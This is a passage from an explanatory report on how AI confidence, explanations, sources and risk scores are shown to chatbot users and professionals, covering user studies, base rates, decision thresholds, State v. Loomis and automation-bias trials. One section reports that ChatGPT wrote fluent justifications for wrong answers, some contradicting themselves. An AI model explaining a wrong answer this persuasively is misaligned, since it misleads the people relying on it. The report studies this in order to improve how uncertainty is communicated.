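A fairer measure is whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' computed confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates had an AUC of about 0.6, only slightly better than chance. The models' explanations left out most of the useful information in their computed confidence.

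Readers relied instead on cues such as length. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words, and short ones made them more confident than a bare "I am sure that the answer is A". The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A provider that asks its chatbot for longer answers may raise trust without meaning to.

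Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. Each participant had seen "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" versions at random. The researchers kept only the judgments where the wording fit the model's confidence, such as "not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In these cases, people estimated the accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

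This was a simulation using the researchers' existing data, and nobody used a chatbot that worked this way throughout. In real use, people might learn to trust the wording more, or stop noticing it. Matching the wording also did not improve decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they did no better when the wording matched. They could recognise doubtful answers, but most had no expertise in the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

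### Marking the doubtful fact

A hedge at the start of an answer applies to the whole answer, even if only one date is in doubt, but a highlight can mark that date. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between two cars using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on a language model. The tool sometimes gave wrong information about the cars. When the researchers marked the measurements that the model had low confidence in, people did more searches to check them.

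This is direct evidence that a mark can prompt people to check. Highlighting worked less well in Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment with law school entrance questions, where people followed less of the correct advice as well as less of the incorrect advice.

The material may explain the difference. A car's measurements are separate facts that a buyer can look up one at a time. In a logical argument, a doubtful word may be one of several good ways to phrase a sound step, so there is no single correct word to look up. Participants had also agreed not to look anything up. Highlights therefore seem best suited to dates, amounts and names. The council could highlight the deadline in an answer about housing allowance and add a note explaining what the color means.

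To do this, the system needs a confidence estimate for each fact, which is harder to get than one for the whole answer. It also has to catch most of the errors, because residents may assume that somebody has checked every unmarked fact.

### Sources and explanations

Chatbots often give reasons for an answer, and many also give links. Both appear to support the answer, but they affect readers differently when it is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested them separately and together on 308 Americans in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was right on half the questions. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

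The table's first two columns of figures show how often people ended up with the right answer. The last two combine these results for a system that is right half the time, like Theta, and for one that is right nine times in ten, assuming people would respond to it the same way.

| What came with the answer | AI right | AI wrong | System right 50% of the time | System right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
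| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people follow Theta's answers more often, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. Without explanations, sources cut the share of people who followed a wrong answer from 78% to 68%.

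The best format depends on how accurate the system is. Sources alone work best for a system that is right half the time, but an explanation with sources does better once accuracy passes about 57%. Explanations persuade people to accept right answers they would otherwise have rejected, and a more accurate system gives more of those. Still, someone who accepted every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time would do better than people using any of these formats. The researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test, so participants' own hunches were especially likely to make them reject a right answer.

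Sources and explanations differ mainly in how easy they make an answer to check. A link saves the resident from searching the council's website for the right page, but an explanation does not. According to Blanchard and colleagues, an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

The explanation also comes from the same model as the answer. If the chatbot has last year's deadline, it can give a fluent but wrong explanation of why that deadline applies. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it generates whatever text best fits that answer. For example, while preparing the Theta experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each of 12 questions was correct and why the wrong answer was correct, and they got a usable explanation for both.

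Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it did not (83%). The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the answers to those three questions may have been easier to doubt anyway. It is more worrying that people still accepted answers that conflicted with their own explanations 70% of the time. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect such contradictions and highlight them.

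Links have weaknesses too. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still got the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of that gap may be due to more careful people clicking more, since participants chose whether to click.

People overstate their use of sources when asked about it. In the 2024 experiment on hedges, participants said they had based their answer on the linked sources in 64% to 72% of cases, but they had opened a link in only 31% to 35%. Some seem to have counted reading the titles as using the sources.

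Links can raise trust even when people don't open them. Several participants in the Theta experiment wrote that links made an answer more credible. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. All the links in this experiment led to real and relevant pages, but not every chatbot's links do. A provider should measure how often its links open and support the answer before treating them as a safeguard. It could also quote the sentence containing the deadline beside the link, so that residents who never click can still compare that sentence with the answer.

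### Giving more than one answer

A list of possible answers, such as conformal prediction produces, can give the reader the alternatives that a hedge leaves out. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot for the deadline for a claim, and two dates are plausible. If it answers "31 March, 55% confident", she learns that the date may be wrong but not what else it could be. If it answers "31 March or 30 April", she can apply by 31 March and be on time in either case.

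Clerks who route letters have no such safe option, because a letter can go to only one department. A list helps them only if they can choose well from it. Suppose that out of 100 letters, 60 get a list with one department, which is right for 55 of them. The other 40 get a list with two departments, which includes the right one for 35. The lists include the right department for 90 letters, so they meet their 90% target. The model's first choice is right for only 20 of the 40 letters with two departments, so a clerk who always accepts it routes 75 letters correctly.

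| What the clerk does with two-department lists | Letters routed correctly |
|---|---|
| Accepts the model's first choice | 55 + 20 = 75 |
| Picks at random | 55 + 17.5 = 72.5 |
| Reads the letter and picks correctly in 28 of the 35 cases | 55 + 28 = 83 |

The lists help an experienced clerk send 8 more letters to the right department, but a clerk who can't tell the departments apart would do better with a single answer. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment were like the second clerk, since they did worse than the model when they overruled it. A list for the public should therefore put the most likely answer first and explain how to choose between the answers.

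The clerk should also be free to choose a department that isn't on the list. The right department is missing from 10 of the 100 lists, so nobody who has to choose from them can get more than 90 right. An expert who gets 93 right without help would do worse if she had to pick from the list.

### When a signal does more harm than none

A badly calibrated signal can leave people worse off than no signal, because it changes which answers they check. Suppose the chatbot gives a resident 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and she has time to check 40. With no signal, she picks 40 at random and, on average, finds 12 errors and misses 18.

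Now suppose the chatbot marks 80 of the answers "95% sure" and 20 "unsure". Only 60 of those 80 are right, which is 75%. The resident checks the 20 unsure answers, finds 10 errors, and stops because the rest look safe. She misses 20 errors, 2 more than she would have missed with no marks. If the chatbot had marked the 80 answers "75% sure", she might have used her other 20 checks on them, found 5 more errors, and missed only 15.

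The signal ranked the answers usefully in both cases, and only the printed number differed. The inflated number did harm because she trusted it and stopped checking.

Zhou and colleagues tested how people respond to miscalibrated wording over time. They gave three more groups of 25 people 50 questions each, with Marvin's full answers and feedback after every choice. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for choosing to look up the answer themselves. For the first group, Marvin's answers sounded sure only when they were right, and people made the correct choice 97% of the time.

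For the second group, Marvin sounded sure of five wrong answers among the first 20 questions, and people chose correctly 76% of the time in that stage. Marvin's wording was accurate for the remaining 30 questions, but people still chose correctly only 86% of the time. They even began to rely slightly more on answers that Marvin had hedged, all of which were wrong. For the third group, Marvin hedged on five right answers early on. People chose correctly 66% of the time at first but later recovered to 98%, so the five confident errors did more lasting damage than the five needless hedges.

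The results suggest that a provider should fix a signal's calibration before launch, since people may keep distrusting the signal after a later repair. This experiment does not show that a bad signal is worse than none, because every group had one. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a person with no signal and no knowledge of capitals would have chosen correctly about half the time, and even the group with the overconfident Marvin did better than that. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because each group had only 25 people.

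### Comparing the formats

| Format | What the system needs | What it helps with | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge in words | A confidence estimate and a tested cut-off | Prompting people to look elsewhere | People disagree about its strength and read unhedged answers as certain |
| Words with a number | The measured accuracy of answers at each level | Judging whether an answer is safe enough to act on | An inflated number stops people from checking |
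| Highlight | A confidence estimate for each fact | Finding the part to check | Unmarked errors look as if someone has checked them |
| Link to a source | A real page that supports the answer | Checking quickly | Few people open it, and it adds credibility anyway |
| Explanation | Only the ability to write one | Accepting right answers, and sometimes spotting a contradiction | It makes wrong answers more convincing |
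| List of answers | Past cases with known answers | Choosing between alternatives, or acting safely under all of them | A single item looks certain, and a long list is little use |

These formats can also make up for each other's weaknesses. In the council's test, 21 of the 60 Polish answers that included a deadline got it wrong. The chatbot could highlight the date in such an answer and add, in Polish, "In our September test, 39 of 60 deadlines were right. Check this one here", with a link to this year's list. The highlight shows the resident which fact to doubt, the count shows her how much to doubt it, and the link lets her check it. The model doesn't have to estimate its confidence in the particular date, because the figure comes from the council's test.

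## Informing professionals who act on a score

Patients, defendants and benefits claimants often never see the scores that affect them, so they depend on a doctor, judge or official to know how much weight a score deserves. That professional needs to know how often people with the same score have the predicted condition, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### What an alarm means for one patient

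Suppose 1,000 patients visit a clinic and 50 of them have a certain condition. A system flags 80% of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system classifies 895 of the 1,000 patients correctly, so its supplier could truthfully call it "90% accurate". Only 40 of the 135 patients with alarms are ill, or 30%, but a doctor could easily take "90% accurate" to mean that a patient with an alarm has a 90% chance of being ill. The accuracy figure also doesn't show that the system is useful, because a program that cleared everybody would be 95% accurate and miss all 50 people with the condition.

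Counts of people make this easier to see. In 1998 the psychologists Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors diagnostic problems of this kind. The doctors worked out the correct probability about 10% of the time from percentages and 46% of the time from counts. A reader who sees 95 false alarms and 40 correct ones doesn't have to remember that 10% of a large healthy group can outnumber 80% of a small ill one.

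Even when the figures were given as counts, more than half the answers were wrong, so a label should give the doctor the finished calculation: "Of 1,000 patients like ours, 135 get an alarm. Of these, 40 have the condition and 95 do not. Another 10 have it and get no alarm."

The words "like ours" matter because the share of right alarms depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is where the system is used. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the share of healthy people who get an alarm, the share of alarms that are right is

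*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table applies this to the same system in four places.

| Base rate | Right alarms per 1,000 patients | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Share of cleared patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% | 18% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 5% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% | 0.2% |

A supplier that tested the system on equal numbers of ill and healthy people could report that 89% of its alarms were right. If a family doctor used it to screen patients of whom 1% were ill, 93 in 100 alarms would be false, even if its sensitivity and specificity were the same as in the test. Those rates can also change from one population to another, so the real gap could be wider or narrower.

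Even a very low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening. In the trial's interim results, 1.5% of the women screened with AI support had a false alarm. Radiologists called back 22 of every 1,000 women and found cancer in about 6 of them, so more than 70% of the women they called back did not have cancer. At Michigan Medicine, where about 7% of hospital stays involved sepsis, 88% of the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model were false.

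### When a score justifies acting

A 30% chance of illness may be enough to justify treatment or far too little, depending on what a mistake would cost. Write *p* for the patient's chance of having the condition, C(miss) for the harm of leaving an ill patient untreated, and C(false alarm) for the harm of treating a healthy one. If the doctor treats, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). If she doesn't, it is *p* × C(miss). Treating does less harm on average when *p* is above

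C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for treatment is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The doctor should therefore treat a patient with an alarm, who has a 30% chance of being ill, but not a patient without one, whose chance is 1.2%. If a miss is only twice as harmful, the threshold rises to 33%, and an alarm no longer justifies treatment.

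The total harm for the clinic's 1,000 patients, counting each false alarm as 1, shows how much the answer depends on these costs:

| Policy | A miss costs 9 | A miss costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with an alarm | 95 + 90 = 185 | 95 + 20 = 115 |
| Treat everyone | 950 | 950 |
| Treat no one | 450 | 100 |

If a miss does the larger amount of harm, the system prevents more than half the harm of treating no one, but with the smaller amount the clinic would do better to ignore the system. At a base rate of 1%, only 7% of alarms are right, so a doctor should not treat on an alarm alone even if a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

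Different actions need different thresholds. A blood test does little harm to a healthy person, so a 30% chance of disease may justify a blood test but not surgery. A label with the instruction "act on high scores" should therefore specify the action.

The rule also works only if *p* is accurate. If the label gives a patient's chance as 12% when it is really 6%, a doctor with a threshold of 10% will treat when she should not.

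A hospital can also work backwards from a threshold it already uses. If its system raises an alarm whenever the chance of illness is above 4%, the hospital is treating a miss as 24 times as bad as a false alarm (0.96/0.04). Its doctors and nurses may never have discussed that ratio and might not agree with it.

### Who should choose the threshold

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that nobody can accept a hypothesis without making a value judgement. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis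 inductive risk.

The threshold formula expresses the same argument in numbers. Patient data can supply *p*, but they can't determine how much worse it is to leave an ill person untreated than to treat a healthy one.

Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the choice to the people who know what is at stake. One hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different costs, so no single threshold for accepting it could suit them all. On this view, a developer should report a probability of 30% and let one doctor order a blood test and another decide against surgery.

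Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%. Jeffrey answered that being 30% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence.

A later argument by Heather Douglas is harder to answer from Jeffrey's position. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she pointed to choices that scientists make before they calculate any probability. Researchers who fed dioxin to rats had to decide which changes in the rats' livers counted as tumours, and experts who later examined the same slides disagreed. Counting doubtful changes as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does. A scientist who can't tell from the slide has to consider which mistake would be worse.

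In a deployed system, Jeffrey's division of labour works if a tested probability reaches someone who knows the stakes and has time to weigh it. Epic partly allows for this by letting each hospital choose its own alert threshold, but the nurse who responds to the alerts may not have that choice. If her screen shows only an alarm or the words "high risk", someone else has already decided how likely sepsis must be to trigger that warning. This is the value judgement Rudner described, and the nurse can't revise it for her patient without seeing the probability.

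Douglas's argument applies even when the screen shows a probability. Epic and the Michigan researchers, for example, defined sepsis differently. A developer who counts doubtful cases as sepsis will train a model that gives higher probabilities to similar patients. The label should therefore include the threshold, the definition of the outcome, and who chose each.

In public decisions, false alarms and misses often harm different people. A false alarm can keep a defendant in jail needlessly, while a miss can harm the victim of a crime by someone a judge released. A software company has no special authority to decide how to trade one harm against the other, so a threshold that affects defendants ought to be public and open to dispute.

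### The written cautions in *State v. Loomis*

A court in Wisconsin has required a label on this kind of score. In 2013 the state charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending from an interview and a criminal record. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision, and risk tools that suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

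Loomis appealed. He argued that he could not test the scores' accuracy because the method was a trade secret, and that he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case instead of on data about groups. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is (California Courts, 2024). Judges also cannot treat the scores as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

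Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits and inform the judge of five cautions:

- The company behind COMPAS treats it as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk.
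- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study in Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- The developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These cautions are more specific than "COMPAS can make mistakes", and the one about Wisconsin describes a gap in testing well. But none includes an error rate. An unsigned comment in the Harvard Law Review, also titled *State v. Loomis* (2017), makes this its main criticism. Judges learn that studies have "raised questions", but not which studies or how serious the questions are. They may become more skeptical without knowing how far to discount a score.

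The court's opinion includes figures on the accuracy of COMPAS that the cautions leave out. A footnote cites a guide for courts that summarised several studies and rated the tool's accuracy as moderate, with values from 0.50 to 0.73. If these are AUCs, as such figures usually are, the lowest is no better than chance. The opinion also reports a 2010 study in California in which the scale for general reoffending reached the conventional standard of 0.70 but the scale for violence did not.

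The caution about group data is true of every probability, including a well-tested one, so it doesn't help a judge distinguish a good score from a bad one. The corrections department gives a more useful example, which the opinion quotes but the cautions omit. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if he has never committed a violent offence. An even better caution would give the judge a count for each score, such as "Of 100 people with this score, 45 were arrested again within two years", with the real number in place of 45.

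The phrase "raised questions" also leaves out a dispute that a judge could understand from counts. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida. According to the Harvard comment, they found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were labelled future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, rejected the analysis. Both sides of such a dispute can report true figures because the base rates differ. The numbers below are invented.

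| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk | 600 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk and arrested again | 360 | 180 |
| Share of high-risk labels that were right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of those not arrested again who had been labelled high risk | 240 of 500 (48%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

A company could say that its label means the same thing in both groups, but a defendant in group A who stays out of trouble could reply that people like him are almost three times as likely to be wrongly labelled as those in the other group. A judge needs both figures and a reminder that the tool counts arrests, which also depend on where the police look.

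The court said its list of cautions should be updated as new data become available. If someone completes a Wisconsin study, for example, the results can replace the caution that no such study exists.

Two of the justices had further doubts. One of them, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked lawyers for both sides how the tool worked and got few answers, yet the court refused Northpointe's request to file a brief explaining it. Abrahamson would have required judges to put their assessment of the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. A trial judge with five sentences of caution is unlikely to be able to evaluate the tool if the state's highest court could not do so after a full hearing.

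Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wanted to make clear that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The case shows how hard this distinction is to enforce. Loomis's judge had named the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation, but later said that he had used the score only to support his other findings and would have passed the same sentence without it. He may have been right, but people are bad at recognising what influenced them. The Harvard comment warns of anchoring, in which a number affects a person's later judgement without their realising it.

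### Whether the cautions change decisions

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the Wisconsin cautions on 878 Americans with jury experience. The experiment used 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants estimated the chance of reoffending and decided whether to grant bail.

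The warnings changed participants' estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. The results were essentially the same when Engel and Grgić-Hlača put the warnings into plain language, and when they added that the machine's predictions had low accuracy.

This last result suggests that adding an error rate would not have made the cautions effective. The threshold rule is one possible explanation. Suppose a participant would refuse bail to anyone with more than a 40% chance of reoffending. If a warning lowers her estimate from 70% to 55%, she will still refuse bail. Being told that the tool is often wrong also doesn't help her identify which defendants it is wrong about.

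The participants were not judges, and no real defendant's freedom depended on their answers. Judges see many scores and may learn to discount them, or stop reading the cautions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) adds that an experiment's design can itself affect how judges respond to risk scores, which it examines with a randomised trial of a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. For now, the best evidence on the *Loomis* cautions is that they change people's views of a defendant's risk but not their decisions.

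### How professionals respond to wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which even very experienced radiologists often failed to notice when a machine was wrong. Each of the 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

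| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these rates apply to the 40 test images, the inexperienced radiologists graded about 62% correctly and the very experienced ones about 71%. The machine's suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 (70%). Having an inexperienced radiologist check the machine therefore gave worse results than accepting every suggestion. The inexperienced group was also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was, which could lead to needless further tests in a real clinic.

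The drop would probably be a different size in practice. As Sánchez notes, the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient was at risk. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also did not test the radiologists without AI, so the radiologists might have misread some of the images with wrong suggestions even without it.

A smaller study in Sánchez's review did include that comparison. Ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. A missing alarm can thus be as misleading as a false one. In the clinic with 1,000 patients, 10 of the 865 without an alarm are ill. If the label describes only the alarms, the doctor has no reason to look for those 10.

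Training has not solved the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Half got the advice unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases.

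Physicians offered the unchanged advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with an interval of 8 to 20. This gap is an average over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the three with flawed advice was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

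The trial shows that trained physicians can be misled, but it doesn't show that the training was useless. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group. Physicians without the course might have done even worse.

Junior staff seem to be most at risk when a tool is wrong. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to review children's records with and without a tool that suggests whether a child has autism. When the tool was wrong, trainees made the right decision 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time. Only about half the participants saw a wrong suggestion, one each, so these percentages come from about ten decisions. Clinicians were highly confident both when the tool was right and when it was wrong.

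People also defer to other people. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. How hard the advice is to check may matter more than its source. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is hard to verify independently. A radiologist can look again at a region the AI has marked, but a physician checking a suggested diagnosis has to work through most of the case herself.

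Professionals can also trust a system too little. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 American physicians worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% for those with access and 74% for the others. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little, but a warning that made them more suspicious of every answer would not have helped.

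In an article by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested that systems should show the probability of each output. A more recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, supports a similar approach. It randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, either alone or with a two-part label. The advice on three of the cases contained inserted errors. The label gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and rated the advice on each case with a number and a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average from three language models made by different developers. Physicians who saw the label scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those who saw the advice alone.

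This is the most encouraging result for a label aimed at professionals, and it fits what happened with the *Loomis* cautions. A general statement of accuracy did not improve decisions about bail, whereas this label also showed which cases to doubt. But the trial tested both parts together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Errors that researchers insert may be easier for other models to catch than a model's natural errors, which the others may share. A hospital should therefore test the traffic light on mistakes its own system has made before giving it to doctors.

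Showing professionals a confidence percentage does not guarantee that they will judge more accurately. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 94 radiographers and students an AI's diagnosis of X-rays, along with its confidence as a percentage and a map of the regions it had used. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 clinical examinations. The feedback generally improved the participants' accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong.

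### When a prediction is too weak to use

A label can tell a judge that a score is weak, but it can't make the score stronger. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that some systems should not be in use at all. By "predictive optimization" they mean using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS is one of their examples. They examined eight consequential applications and found that the same seven objections applied to each:

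- A good prediction doesn't show which action would help.
- The outcome in the records is not what the decision-maker cares about.
- The people the system is used on differ from those in its training data.
- Much of a person's future can't be predicted.
- The system works worse for some groups.
- People can't effectively challenge the decision.
- People change their behaviour to suit the measure.

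Better labels would address few of these problems. A label could disclose that a system works worse for some groups, for example, but those groups would still get worse predictions. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan write that predictive AI in law has serious limitations, which cast doubt on the validity of some applications.

The threshold rule shows what "too weak" could mean in practice. Suppose 400 of 1,000 defendants will be arrested again. A score with an AUC of about 0.70 might correctly flag 260 of them (65%) and wrongly flag 216 of the other 600 (36%). Of the defendants it flagged, 55% would be arrested again, compared with 27% of those it didn't flag.

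The flag can change a decision only if the threshold for acting lies between 27% and 55%. If a judge thinks that jailing someone needlessly is twice as bad as failing to jail someone who reoffends, her threshold is 67%, so the flag alone would never justify jail. For a cheap and harmless measure, such as a text message reminding people of court dates, the threshold might be 5%, so the court should send the message to everyone, regardless of the flag. An accurate label would help the judge see that she should ignore the score in both cases.

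Defenders of the score can reply that it is useful when help is scarce. If a job programme has 100 places, choosing people at random would give about 40 places to defendants who would otherwise be arrested again, while choosing from those flagged would give them about 55. That is a real gain, and a wrong flag does little harm. But the argument assumes that the programme works for the people at highest risk. If it works best for people at moderate risk, the court has predicted the wrong thing, which is the first objection on the list.

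A more common reply is that judges make predictions anyway. As the Harvard comment acknowledges, they have long relied on intuition, and an "unspoken clinical prediction" can also lead to a harsher sentence. If a judge's guesses are less accurate than COMPAS, taking away the score could make her decisions worse. This reply is stronger where the law requires a prediction, as it often does for bail, than where the decision could rest on something else. The Wisconsin court noted that the risk of future crime does not affect how much punishment someone deserves for a past one, and called risk scores "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence.

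Some flaws can also be repaired. Sánchez describes an audit of a commercial program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. When the auditors simulated a version that used a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Wang and colleagues argue that redesign does not easily remove their objections, but in this simulation it removed much of one because the hospital had records of illness. Courts have no equivalent record of crimes that never led to an arrest.

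The argument does not extend to every score. A system that screens mammograms for cancer estimates whether the patient already has it, and a biopsy can soon check the result. There is no such check on whether a defendant held in jail would have reoffended if released.

Wang and colleagues argue that developers should have to show that a system does no harm before anyone uses it. The full MASAI trial, with 105,934 women, shows that developers in medicine can meet this kind of demand. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and no more cancers surfaced between screening rounds than with standard screening. By contrast, hundreds of American hospitals had adopted Epic's first sepsis model before any independent evaluation.

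## Reporting evidence that does not settle the question

A developer who has to show that a system does no harm may run a careful test and still not get a clear answer. The test may be too small, or the result may change with the scoring rule. An executive or a regulator still has to decide, and the wording of the report can influence that decision either way.

### "No significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

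Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Both groups could search the internet. The main outcome was whether they finished a sequence of three laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) finished. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced it.

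The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Many readers would conclude that the models did not help, but the interval is too wide to support that.

A trial's power is its chance of producing a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had a power of only about 36% to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They would have needed more than 300 people in each group for 80% power.

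Failing to find an effect is strong evidence that the effect is absent only if the test would probably have found it. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that the models double the odds and that they do nothing. A trial like this one finds no significant difference 64% of the time if they double the odds, and about 95% of the time if they do nothing. This result therefore lowers her probability that the models double the odds from 50% to 64/(64 + 95), or 40%. If the trial had 90% power, the same result would have lowered it to about 10%.

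The trial is more informative about how many novices can finish at all. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without models and 40.4% with them. The 95% interval for the group with models is about 2% to 13%, which firmly contradicts the 40.4%. The trial does not contradict the assumption that models would roughly double the success rate (40.4/18.8 ≈ 2.1), because that ratio lies inside the trial's interval for the ratio. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion. That fairly describes how few people finished, but it is too strong as a claim about the ratio.

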